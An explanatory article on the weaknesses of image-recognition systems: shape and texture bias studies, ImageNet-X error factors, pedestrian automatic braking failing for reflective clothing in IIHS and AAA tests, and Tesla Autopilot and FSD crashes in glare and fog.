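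Shape bias is also a ratio, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises anything. A network that names 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures has a shape bias of 80%, and so does one that names 80% and 20%. The ratio also depends on which answers are permitted. When Kim and colleagues restricted convolutional networks to the test's categories, the networks named the shape in 20% of the pictures and the texture in 30%, a shape bias of 40%. When the same networks could give any of ImageNet's 1,000 labels, they named the shape in 4% and the texture in 21%, and the shape bias fell to 16%. They named neither in three-quarters of the pictures. On a new set of pictures with clearer cues, convolutional networks recognised 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures, so they can use both.

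### Removing one cue at a time

A cue-conflict picture shows which cue an observer follows when two cues point to different objects. Cues rarely conflict in ordinary photographs, where an animal shaped like a cat also has a cat's fur. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) therefore measured how much accuracy an observer loses when one cue is weakened and the others are left mostly unchanged.

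They also objected to the older experiment. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object with the texture, so texture takes up more of the picture. The textures also carry colours and pieces of outline. And people answered by clicking on icons that were themselves silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards judging by shape.

Burgert and colleagues took 800 photographs in 16 categories and showed them to 20 people, for 200 milliseconds each, and to 12 models. To weaken shape, they cut each picture into a grid of squares and shuffled them. A grid of 3 by 3 breaks up the overall outline but keeps parts such as a wheel or an ear, while a grid of 6 by 6 breaks up many of the parts too. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each observer kept:

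| Observer | Shuffled 3 × 3 | Shuffled 6 × 6 | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 lost about a fifth of its accuracy without texture, but nearly three-quarters when the 6 by 6 shuffle destroyed the parts of objects. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. With better training, the same type of network kept 61.8% of its accuracy under that shuffle, up from 27.6%. CLIP came close to people in every column.

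Comparing the columns is risky because the researchers may not have removed as much texture as shape. By their own measures, the 6 by 6 shuffle left about 18% of the shape information in the pictures, while a smoothing filter at almost the same setting left 52% of the texture. A network might lose more accuracy from shuffling simply because shuffling removes more information.

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this. They described every picture by a fixed set of simple measurements of its patterns at several scales, with no neural network involved. In the undamaged pictures, those measurements differ more between categories than within them. Separability, J, expresses this as a ratio, and the damage index is the share of it that a distortion destroys:

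J = spread between categories / spread within categories

damage index = 1 − (J of distorted pictures / J of clean pictures)

If J falls from 2.0 to 1.2, for example, the index is 0.4. Jiang and colleagues blurred the pictures to weaken texture and warped them to weaken shape, each at many strengths, and compared accuracy where the two distortions had similar index values. All five convolutional networks lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping. On this evidence, the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found.

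Matching the strengths may not be the only cause of the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also replaced shuffling with warping, which bends outlines instead of breaking them apart. Their blur also damaged shape, reducing two measures of it to 79% and 57% of their original values. An index built from simple measurements may not capture what information in a picture is useful to a network or a person. It is still unclear whether ordinary convolutional networks depend more on texture or on local shape. The two studies' results are more consistent for newer designs. In both, vision transformers mostly kept more accuracy than ordinary convolutional networks when either cue was weakened.

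Vision-language models rely on shape more than the older networks do, but less than people. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, showed them the original cue-conflict pictures with a multiple-choice question. Their shape bias ranged from 52.9% to 73.8%, compared with 22% for ResNet-50 and 96% for people. Changing only the wording of the question could move the score as low as 49% or as high as 72%, with little effect on accuracy, and models were easier to steer towards texture than towards shape. A model whose answer changes with the question must have information about both cues, so it may have registered the shape even when it answers by texture. These models, which included GPT-4V and the first Gemini, are now several generations old, and the faults that Kim and colleagues found in the pictures also affect their scores.

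### Colour

People hardly need colour to recognise everyday objects in photographs. In the test by Burgert and colleagues, people kept 99.9% of their accuracy without colour. The models kept between 85.9% and 98.7%, and the lowest figure came from a small network designed for phones. Removing colour also did little harm to either students or networks in the 2017 comparison. In their 2018 experiments, Geirhos and colleagues found no difference between people and networks on grey pictures, but they used only pictures that all four networks already recognised in colour, so the objects were easy.

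Colour matters more in some medical, aerial and satellite images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 separately on five medical collections, including skin lesions, blood cells and stained tissue. Turning the images grey substantially reduced accuracy on all the collections except the chest X-rays, which are already grey. Models trained on aerial and satellite images also lost accuracy without colour. They lost more accuracy than the other models when texture was smoothed away, probably because fields and housing estates look like patterns from above. Nobody tested people on these images, so the results don't show whether experts depend less on colour and texture than the models do.

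Shifting colours produced much the same overall pattern across everyday, medical and aerial images as removing them. The researchers swapped the red, green and blue values in each picture, which changes the hues without altering the outlines. This matters particularly for medical photography, because a different camera or lamp can shift the colour of every image a clinic takes.

### Pose and clutter

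People and networks agree much better about which viewpoints are difficult. In *Humans and deep networks largely agree on which kinds of variation*, Kheradpisheh, Ghodrati and colleagues (2016) used 3D computer models of cars, ships, motorcycles and animals so they could control each object's position, size and rotation. They rotated objects both in the plane of the picture, like turning a photograph on a table, and in depth, which brings a different side into view. At the hardest of four levels, size and position varied by up to 60% and rotation by up to 90 degrees either way.

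Eighty-nine people took part in ten experiments, seeing each picture for 25 milliseconds or less. Rotation in depth was the hardest change for them, followed by size, rotation in the plane and position. Removing rotation in depth while keeping the other three changes raised accuracy at the hardest level by about 20 percentage points on natural backgrounds. AlexNet and a 19-layer version of VGG did worst under much the same conditions. Changes in position are easy for a convolutional network because it applies the same filters across the whole image. Turning an object in depth hides some of its features and reveals others, and shrinking it removes detail, so both change how much useful information the picture contains.

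The networks were more accurate than people in these tests, but the comparison was uneven. People saw each picture for only a few hundredths of a second, while the researchers trained the final step of each network on 1,200 pictures of the same kind as the test pictures. The difference in accuracy is therefore less informative than the fact that the same conditions were harder for both. This similarity is compatible with the low error consistency reported in the previous section, since people and networks can both make more errors on rotated objects without getting the same pictures wrong.

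The same study directly measured how clutter affects people. On a plain grey background, people named more than 90% of the objects correctly even at the hardest level. On photographs of unrelated scenes, their accuracy fell substantially as the objects varied more. Kheradpisheh and colleagues chose the scenes at random, so a ship might appear in a street and the surroundings gave no help. They did not test the networks on plain backgrounds, so the experiment does not show how much clutter reduces the networks' accuracy.

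Luminance and contrast explained neither people's accuracy nor their reaction times. This is only limited evidence against the common claim, because the researchers did not deliberately vary the lighting. Ordinary differences in contrast between pictures seem to matter little compared with rotating the object. The results do not cover fog or a coat on an unlit road.

### Sorting everyday errors by cause

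*ImageNet-X* comes closest to testing the common claim directly, because it examines errors on ordinary photographs that nobody has distorted. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 test pictures with three typical pictures from the same category. The annotators ticked which of 16 factors made the picture different, such as pose, background, colour or darker lighting, and described the difference in words. From these descriptions the researchers chose one main factor per picture. They then analysed the errors of about 2,200 models with a simple measure:

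error ratio = error rate on pictures with the factor / overall error rate

An error ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. One vision transformer got 16% of all the pictures wrong. Its error ratio for unusual texture was about 2.1, so it failed on roughly 34% of the pictures with unusual texture.

Texture, occlusion and subcategory had the highest ratios across very different models, while pose, background, colour and brighter lighting had low ones. "Texture" here means that an object has an unusual surface, such as a shorn sheep's, and "subcategory" means that it is an unusual type within its category, such as a minivan among cars. The high ratio for texture fits the idea that models rely on texture, since a model that used only outlines would have less trouble with the sheep. However, this ratio is a different measurement from shape bias.

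The evidence on darkness is mixed. In the main comparison of 209 models, darker pictures are among those that the models handle well, but the appendix lists darkness as a weakness of both ResNet-50 and the vision transformer. Darkness was the main factor in only 123 pictures, so a few more or fewer errors could change the result.

Lighting cannot be the main cause of errors on photographs like those in ImageNet-X. Annotators marked 515 pictures as "darker" and 95 as "brighter", at most 610 out of 50,000. The vision transformer made about 8,000 errors in total, so even if it had failed on all 610, lighting could account for less than 8% of its errors. We can't calculate a similar limit for contrast or clutter because neither was among the 16 factors, though "multiple objects" is close to clutter and models did poorly on it.

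Changes in pose seem easy for image-recognition systems in ImageNet-X and hard in the experiments of Kheradpisheh and colleagues, but the two studies tested changes of different sizes. The ImageNet-X annotators marked pose for about 80% of the photographs, often for a small change such as a dog facing left instead of right. Turning a car by 90 degrees is a much bigger change, and photographers tend to avoid views that make the subject hard to recognise.

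Some of ImageNet's labels are wrong, so some of the models' apparent errors may not be real errors. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the wrong labels were concentrated on the same factors as the models' errors. For example, both the person writing the label and the network can misidentify an unusual breed of dog. The researchers also used a network to choose the typical pictures, picking the three that ResNet-50 labelled most confidently. The annotators were therefore describing how a picture differed from ones that were easy for a network.

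Fixing one weakness can make another worse. Randomly changing the colours and brightness of the training pictures made ResNet-50 more robust to unusual colours and darker pictures but more sensitive to pose. Blurring the training pictures helped with texture but also made the model more sensitive to pose. Models trained on larger collections of pictures did better on all the factors, while training methods designed to improve robustness made no significant difference.

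### What it means for a property to dominate

A property can be responsible for many errors because it is common or because it is severe. The counts from ImageNet-X show how far apart these can be. Suppose that a model fails on 14% of the pictures whose main difference is pose, and on 50% of those whose main difference is darkness. The error rates are invented, but the numbers of pictures are real:

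| Main difference | Pictures | Error rate | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | 15,031 | 14% | about 2,100 |
| Darkness | 123 | 50% | about 60 |

The model makes over 30 times as many errors on pictures with a pose problem as on dark pictures, even though it is more than three times as likely to fail on any given dark picture. Some of these errors would have happened anyway. If the model fails on 10% of similar pictures with neither problem, pose causes about 600 extra errors and darkness about 50.

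If the same model runs on a camera that works at night and takes 15,000 dark pictures, a 50% error rate produces about 7,500 errors, and darkness becomes by far the bigger problem. A carmaker therefore cannot use a ranking based on web photographs to determine what will cause most errors on unlit roads. A high error rate at night also does not show that darkness causes most errors overall.

How much a condition lowers accuracy depends on how strongly a researcher applies it, and there is no natural way to say how many stops of exposure equal a 30-degree turn. Measures taken from the image itself can mislead. When Jiang and colleagues moved a picture five pixels sideways, two standard scores for shape fell sharply, even though anyone could still recognise the object. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by building a difficulty scale from human accuracy, which matches conditions that people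 find equally hard. If a model does much worse in one of these matched conditions than in another, it has a weakness that people do not share.

Nearly black pictures were among the most damaging in SNAP, but people did worse on them than the best models did. Overexposed pictures were more specifically a problem for models, because people still read them well. If those results hold outside the laboratory, a person checking a model's answers on a screen could correct many of its mistakes on overexposed pictures but would be little help with nearly black ones.

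## Pedestrians in reflective clothing and automatic braking

People often wear reflective clothing at night because it greatly increases their contrast with a dark road, which makes them easier for drivers to see. However, a car's automatic emergency braking can fail to respond to a person wearing it. In January 2025, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, published a test in which two of three cars did not slow down at all for a dummy wearing reflective strips.

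### How reflective clothing works

A matt coat scatters headlamp light in every direction, so very little of it reaches the driver. Retroreflective material contains tiny glass beads or prisms that send much of the light back the way it came. As the motoring magazine Autotouring explains, this works only if the light source and the driver's eye are close together. Seen from a pedestrian 50 metres away, a headlamp and an eye 0.8 metres apart are separated by an angle of less than 1 degree. At 10 metres the angle is almost 5 degrees, and more of the returned light misses the driver. A camera behind the windscreen is in roughly the same position as the driver's eye.

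Under 10 lux of headlamp light, the dark coat in the first section had a luminance of 0.127 cd/m², and a white coat would have about 2.2 cd/m². A retroreflective strip that sends back 50 cd/m² for every lux it receives would have a luminance of 500 cd/m², over 200 times that of the white coat and almost 4,000 times that of the dark one. Street lamps hardly brighten the strip for a driver, because it sends most of their light back up towards the lamps.

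The position of the strips also matters. Strips on the joints and limbs move in a pattern that people quickly recognise as someone walking. Psychologists call this pattern biological motion, or "biomotion" in *Making Nighttime Pedestrians Safer Using Innovative Clothing Designs*, a study that tested running and walking clothes with 14 young drivers on a closed road.

### The IIHS test

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three small SUVs from 2023: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car drove at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult-sized dummy on a pedestrian crossing. The dummy crossed from the near side of the road in some runs and the far side in others.

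The pedestrian dummy wore all black, all white, a reflective running jacket with black trousers, or black clothing with reflective strips 3 centimetres wide on the limbs and joints. Road lighting at the crossing was 0, 10 or 20 lux; the Federal Highway Administration recommends 20. The researchers tested every combination with low-beam headlamps and used high beams only with the black outfit on the unlit road.

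They made up to three runs in each condition and stopped early if a car clearly responded or clearly failed to. The cars hit the dummy in 59% of the 167 runs, but the Forester accounted for only one of those collisions:

| Car | Runs | Runs with a collision | Average speed reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda CR-V | 55 | 84% | 22% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 59 | 88% | 41% |
| Subaru Forester | 53 | 2% | 98% |

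IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average speed reduction for each outfit and level of light. A reduction of 100% means the car stopped in time, while a car that slows by 40% hits the dummy at 24 km/h.

| Car and road lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White | Black, high beams |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
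| Honda, 0 lux | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% |
| Honda, 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% | not tested |
| Honda, 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% | not tested |
| Mazda, 0 lux | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% | 68% |
| Mazda, 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% | not tested |
| Mazda, 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% | not tested |
| Subaru, 0 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Subaru, 10 lux | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% | not tested |
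| Subaru, 20 lux | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | not tested |

The Mazda showed the clearest effect at 20 lux, slowing by 84% for the dummy in black but not at all when the researchers added reflective strips to the same clothing. The Honda's speed reduction at 20 lux fell from 39% to zero. On the unlit road with low beams, the Honda did not slow for any outfit, so those runs provide no evidence about the effect of clothing.

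Higher contrast did not reliably help. The Mazda slowed much less for white clothing than for black at 20 lux, and the Honda slowed less for white clothing at 20 lux than at 10. Each average comes from at most six runs, and Kidd and Spivey did no statistical tests, so some of these differences could be due to chance. The zeros for the strips are more convincing because they recur at every light level in both cars.

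The Forester's only collision also involved the strips. According to IIHS, the car slowed by more than 80% even in that run, but this does not fit the paper's averages. If the other 52 runs ended in a full stop, an average of 98% across all 53 means the car slowed by at most about 20% in the collision run. The 82% in the table is probably the average of several runs, most of them successful. The strips may therefore have interfered with the Forester's braking as well, though a single run is weak evidence.

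### Cameras and radar

All three cars had at least one forward-facing camera, and two also had radar. Kidd and Spivey do not identify those two, but since only one car lacked radar, at least one of the Honda and the Mazda must have had it. Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so darkness and headlamp glare do not affect it. Blinded cameras alone therefore cannot explain why both cars failed to brake.

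Streetsblog USA (2022) reported that in earlier IIHS tests of eight vehicles, those with radar also identified pedestrians no better than those with cameras alone. This may be because of how the software combines the sensors. Radar measures distance and speed well but gives only a rough idea of shape, so a carmaker may program the car to brake only if the camera confirms that an echo comes from a person. This reduces false alarms, but the car will not brake if the camera's detector misses the person. It is unknown whether the Honda or the Mazda works this way.

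### Three possible explanations

IIHS measured how the cars braked, but not what their cameras recorded or how their detectors scored the dummy. A detector may have missed the dummy completely or scored it just below the threshold for braking. Kidd and Spivey call the cause unclear, and the three explanations below are conjecture.

Clipping may explain these failures: the strips may have saturated the camera, with glare spreading over the parts of the body next to them, or a shorter exposure may have hidden the black clothing. The Mazda's results count against the simplest version of this idea, because on the unlit road the car slowed more for the jacket than for plain black clothing, even though the jacket has a larger reflective area than the strips. The Honda slowed for neither the jacket nor the strips, so clipping could still explain its failures.

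Kidd and Spivey suggest another explanation, that the strips broke the dummy's outline into separate pieces. This fits the Mazda's results better, because a jacket leaves the upper body in one piece. A driver can recognize a walking person from the moving strips, but a detector that examines one frame at a time gets only a few bright bars. Poor lighting on the rest of the body cannot be the reason, because at 20 lux the Mazda slowed sharply for the same black clothing without strips.

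The detectors may also have been trained on too few pictures of people in such clothing. Carmakers do not usually publish their training data, but they know what the standard tests involve. The dummies in the regular IIHS test wear black shirts and blue trousers, and Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage companies to design their systems too narrowly. In the institute's earlier night-time test, the CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating and the Forester the top rating, "superior". IIHS had not rated the CX-5.

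Replacing the reflective strips with white cloth of the same size could help separate the effects of brightness and pattern, because the dummy would keep its broken outline but lose most of its brightness. If a car then braked, brightness was probably the problem, and if it still failed to brake, the pattern was the more likely cause. To test the effect of training, a manufacturer would have to retrain its detector with pictures of reflective clothing and repeat the runs.

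### Road workers' clothing

Road workers usually wear their strips on bright orange or yellow cloth, not on black. Kidd and Spivey thought that the brighter cloth might preserve the outline of the body and left this question to later research. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) provides a partial answer from four other cars. AAA, an American motoring association, dressed a crossing dummy in either ordinary clothes or a fluorescent shirt and trousers with reflective material, and drove each car towards it at 40 km/h. The night runs used low beams and no street lighting. This table shows how many collisions each car avoided in five runs:

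| Car | Day, ordinary clothes | Day, high-visibility | Night, ordinary clothes | Night, high-visibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honda Accord (2024) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 5 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

At night, the four cars together avoided 12 of 20 collisions with the dummy in ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with it in high-visibility clothes. Although the totals were similar, the clothing affected individual cars differently. With the high-visibility clothes, the Malibu and the Tesla did slightly better, while the Accord gave no warning and did not brake in any of its five runs.

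The Accord had stopped for the same clothes in all five daytime runs, so their colour and pattern did not cause the failure on their own. The fluorescent cloth did not prevent the problem at night, when headlamps make the reflective material much brighter than the cloth around it. Clipping or a broken outline explains this more easily than a general lack of high-visibility clothing in the training pictures, though night pictures of such clothing may have been rare.

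Each condition had only five runs. At night, the Accord braked in three runs with ordinary clothes and in none with high-visibility clothes. If clothing made no difference, three braking runs out of ten would all be in ordinary clothes about one time in twelve. The CR-V's results make the finding more persuasive, since Honda makes both cars, but AAA did not investigate whether they share a detector.

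The Tesla's daytime results need a different explanation. Its automatic brakes did not activate in any of the five runs with ordinary clothes. In three of those runs, the car avoided the dummy only because the test driver lifted off the accelerator after the warning and the electric motor slowed the car. With high-visibility clothes, the automatic brakes activated every time.

### Crashes on dark roads

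*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) used real-world crash records to compare cars with and without pedestrian braking, among models on which it was an optional extra. One comparison used crashes per insured vehicle per year. Another compared pedestrian crashes with a type of crash that the system cannot affect, which helps to correct for differences in how much people drive. Cars with the system had 25–27% fewer pedestrian crashes and 29–30% fewer pedestrian crashes that caused injuries.

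Automatic braking reduced pedestrian crash risk by about 32% in daylight and 33% on lit roads at night, but IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* (2022) reported no difference at night on roads without street lights. This limits how many deaths the technology can prevent, because nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the United States happen in darkness.

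Cicchino also found no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more, or when the car was turning. Unlit roads are often fast roads, so it is hard to separate the effects of darkness and speed using crash records alone. In the clothing test, every car was travelling at only 25 mph, and darkness was still a problem for the Honda and the Mazda. With the dummy in black on the unlit road, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%.

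Reflective strips are unlikely to explain much of the crash data, because few pedestrians wear them. The test runs with black clothing are more relevant, and poor lighting caused many of the failures in those runs. The strips caused a different kind of failure, in which the cars did not brake even though the strips made the dummy brighter.

The crash study covers cars sold before 2022, and newer ones may do better. When AAA tested the same four models in 2019, they hit the dummy in all 16 night runs. In 2025, the newer versions avoided it in 12 of 20 runs when it wore ordinary clothes.

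### Replies from carmakers and later ratings

In Streetsblog USA's *Alarming Report Shows that Two Auto-Braking Systems Can’t See People* (2025), Mazda said its engineers were already using the results, with special attention to pedestrians at night. Honda said it would analyse what it called "non-standard" testing to improve future models. Neither company explained why its car had failed. Kidd advised pedestrians to keep wearing reflective strips, because drivers can see them and still do most of the braking. His test did not include drivers, so this advice is based on earlier research into how people see at night.

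The test covered only three cars, one adult dummy and one speed, and the dummy was crossing the road in every run. The results cannot show how common the problem is among other car models, or how the cars tested would respond to a child, a cyclist or a worker standing still.

IIHS has since made its awards harder to earn. IIHS (2026) requires a good rating in the pedestrian test for its highest award, Top Safety Pick+, and The Brake Report lists the redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 among the winners. The pedestrian test includes night runs with both low and high beams (IIHS, *Front crash prevention*), so the new CX-5 has passed a demanding test in the dark. But the standard test did not include reflective strips when IIHS published the clothing study, and a good rating does not show that the new car would brake for someone wearing them.

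## Glare, fog and a white trailer in Tesla crashes

On the afternoon of 7 May 2016, a lorry turned left across a divided highway near Williston, Florida, and a Tesla Model S drove into the side of its trailer at 74 mph (119 km/h). The car passed underneath, which tore off its roof and killed the driver. He was using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of automatic steering and cruise control, which still required him to watch the road. Tesla said that Autopilot had not detected the white trailer against a brightly lit sky, which would mean that low contrast caused the error.

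### The white trailer

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gave a different explanation in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). Tesla had not designed the car's systems to identify a lorry crossing its path. The collision warning and automatic emergency braking were designed to detect slow, stopped or braking vehicles ahead in the same lane. This was normal at the time: when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, surveyed a dozen manufacturers, none said its emergency braking could handle crossing traffic. NHTSA also tested a Model S and a rival car on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to vehicles that crossed or turned across its path, so the Model S would probably have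 hit a dark trailer too.

The light that afternoon also doesn't fit Tesla's account very well. The sun was high and behind the car, and a witness told investigators that glare was not a problem. In the first section's example, a white trailer received 12,000 lux and was about 5% darker than a sky of 3,000 cd/m². But the side of the Williston trailer facing the car may have been in direct sunlight. At 50,000 lux, a reasonable guess for such a surface, its luminance would be 0.75 × 50,000 / π, or about 11,900 cd/m². That is about four times as bright as the same sky, a contrast of about +3. A camera would easily record that edge unless its exposure was long enough to clip both the trailer and the sky to white.

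These luminances are guesses, and they can't be checked against a picture because none of the images investigators recovered from the car's camera showed the crash. Low contrast therefore can't be ruled out. The car also had radar, but it would brake for an object it couldn't classify only if the camera and radar both detected it. If the camera couldn't distinguish the trailer from the sky, that could have kept the car from braking even if the radar detected the trailer.

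The radar system may also have ignored the lorry. Car radar distinguishes moving vehicles from signs and bridges partly by how fast they approach or recede. A lorry crossing at a right angle is not itself moving toward or away from the car, so its echo resembles that of a fixed object, and software often ignores fixed objects to avoid braking for every sign. The NTSB did not establish whether this happened at Williston.

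The driver had a clear view for up to 10.4 seconds and did not brake. He had last touched the controls 1 minute 51 seconds before the crash, when he set the cruising speed. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip, during which the car detected his hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The NTSB attributed the crash to the lorry driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it put down to overreliance on the automation. Given that inattention, his failure to brake does not show that the white trailer was hard to see.

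### A similar crash before dawn

On 1 March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 on Autopilot was travelling at 69 mph (111 km/h) in Delray Beach, Florida, when it hit the trailer of a lorry crossing the highway. Again the car went under the trailer and the driver died. The crash happened at 6:17 in the morning, just before twilight, on a stretch without street lighting, so the trailer was not set against a bright sky.

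According to the NTSB report *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla told investigators that the vision system had not consistently detected and tracked the lorry. Tesla said the car would brake only if the camera and radar detections matched, which they never did. It added that it had not designed the braking for crossing traffic or high speeds, and that unusual vehicle shapes could delay or prevent classification.

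The car's forward camera recorded about six seconds of video before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it. The lorry is visible in the video, so the camera captured it, and the fault was in the model or in Tesla's decision not to cover crossing traffic. Darkness may still have contributed, because a model that detects a lorry only in some frames is probably close to its detection threshold. The trailer had red and white reflective tape along its lower edge, and the car's low beams were on. Nobody tested whether the tape interfered with detection, as the strips may have done in the IIHS tests.

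The driver switched on automatic steering 9.9 seconds before the crash, and the car detected no hands on the wheel for the last 7.7 seconds. At that speed, the first reminder to hold the wheel would have come after about 25 seconds, or 770 metres. According to Tesla's manual, Autopilot was for limited-access highways with no cross traffic, but the software allowed it on any road with adequate lane markings. This highway had 34 side roads and driveways in five miles. After the Williston crash, the NTSB had recommended that Tesla and other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla later argued that such limits do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it.

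Both cars failed to respond to a lorry crossing their path, one in bright sunshine and the other in the dark, so crossing traffic explains the crashes better than contrast does.

### The investigation into Full Self-Driving

A later Tesla system, Full Self-Driving (FSD), provides better evidence about visibility. Despite its name, FSD also needs a driver to supervise it, though it does more than Autopilot, such as responding to traffic signals. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and FSD now relies on cameras alone.

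NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars, PE24031, on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026, the agency closed that evaluation and opened an engineering analysis of an estimated 3,203,754 cars, EA26002, in separate documents both titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). NHTSA must take this step before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail.

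NHTSA's table lists nine crashes, two "injury incidents", one injured person and one death. Reuters reported one fatal crash and two injury crashes, which sounds like three separate events. Since only one person was injured, NHTSA probably counted the fatal crash as one of the two injury incidents.

In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions impairing its cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA does not say how many of these additional crashes there were, so the finding about the vehicle ahead may not apply to all nine.

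Tesla reported the fatal crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing an update to its visibility warnings the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. It would probably not have changed the other six. NHTSA is also examining six later incidents that may be related.

Nine crashes among 3.2 million cars do not give a crash rate, because many owners may rarely use FSD, and NHTSA had no total for the distance they had driven with it in fog or glare. NHTSA also believes that Tesla may have under-reported crashes for part of the period, because limits in the company's data and labelling kept it from identifying them consistently.

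### How glare and fog reduce contrast

Glare adds scattered light to the picture. If the lens spreads an even veil of light over a vehicle and its background, the difference between them stays the same but their total brightness rises:

contrast with glare = (object luminance − background luminance) /

A dark car with a luminance of 500 cd/m² against a background of 2,000 cd/m² has a contrast of −0.75. A veil of scattered light that adds 8,000 cd/m² to both reduces the contrast to −1,500 / 10,000, or −0.15, and clipping in the camera can then remove the rest.

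Fog scatters light between the object and the camera, so its effect depends on distance. Meteorologists define visibility roughly as the distance at which an object keeps 5% of its contrast against the horizon, which gives:

contrast in fog = original contrast × 0.05^(distance / visibility)

When visibility is 200 metres, the same dark car has a contrast of −0.04 at 200 metres, −0.08 at 150 and −0.17 at 100. The contrast strengthens as the camera gets closer, so fog tends to delay detection. Low sun can hide a vehicle at any distance for as long as it shines into the lens.

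An edge with a contrast of −0.08 is faint, but it is still in the image, and a good model might detect it. Someone would have to look at the recorded frames to separate sensor failures from model failures in the nine crashes. NHTSA asked Tesla for the videos in July 2026 and has not published any.

### Noticing, warning and leaving time to act

Degradation detection is meant to protect the driver when the cameras' view is no longer clear enough. When conditions worsen, the system has to detect the change, determine whether to keep driving, and alert the driver, who then has to look up, understand the situation and brake or steer. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how much time passes between these stages, from when an obscured area comes into view until FSD switches itself off.

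A driving system can't tell that its view is poor from a lack of detections alone, because the detector reports nothing both when fog hides a stopped car and when the road is empty. It needs some other sign, such as faded lane markings or large areas of clipped pixels. NHTSA's questions suggest that Tesla trains a model to recognise poor visibility. The agency asks about the training pictures and score thresholds for two components, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and how many of those pictures show fog, glare or dust. Such a model can itself fail in conditions that were rare in its training set.

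It also needs a threshold, and if that threshold causes too many false alarms, drivers learn to ignore the warnings. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked why, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers. A driver who is watching the road could easily miss a silent yellow message on a screen.

The time available can be worked out for a car at 108 km/h (67 mph), which covers 30 metres every second. Suppose that a stationary vehicle is ahead, that the driver takes 2 seconds to respond to an alert, and that the car then slows by 6 metres per second every second, which is firm braking on a dry road:

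distance needed = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

This gives 30 × 2 + 30² / (2 × 6) = 60 + 75 = 135 metres. The alert must therefore come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle. With later alerts, the car hits it at these speeds:

| Time of alert before impact | Distance left | Distance left after reaction | Speed at impact |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.5 seconds | 135 m | 75 m | 0 km/h |
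| 4 seconds | 120 m | 60 m | 48 km/h |
| 3 seconds | 90 m | 30 m | 84 km/h |
| 1 second | 30 m | none | 108 km/h |

An alert one second before the crash comes too late here, because the driver will not have begun to brake. A driver who was looking at a phone and needs 4 seconds to react would need 195 metres to stop. If the vehicle ahead is moving at 72 km/h and does not brake, the driver needs a gap of only about 28 metres.

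The example also shows why a system should warn the driver about fog before it detects a vehicle. If the cameras can detect a stopped car only within 100 metres, a driver travelling at 108 km/h can't stop in time even if the alert is instant. A visibility warning can come earlier because it doesn't depend on detecting the car. The car could also slow itself down. At about 89 km/h, a driver with the same reaction time and braking can stop within 100 metres. NHTSA asks Tesla whether FSD brakes or slows before or as it hands over control.

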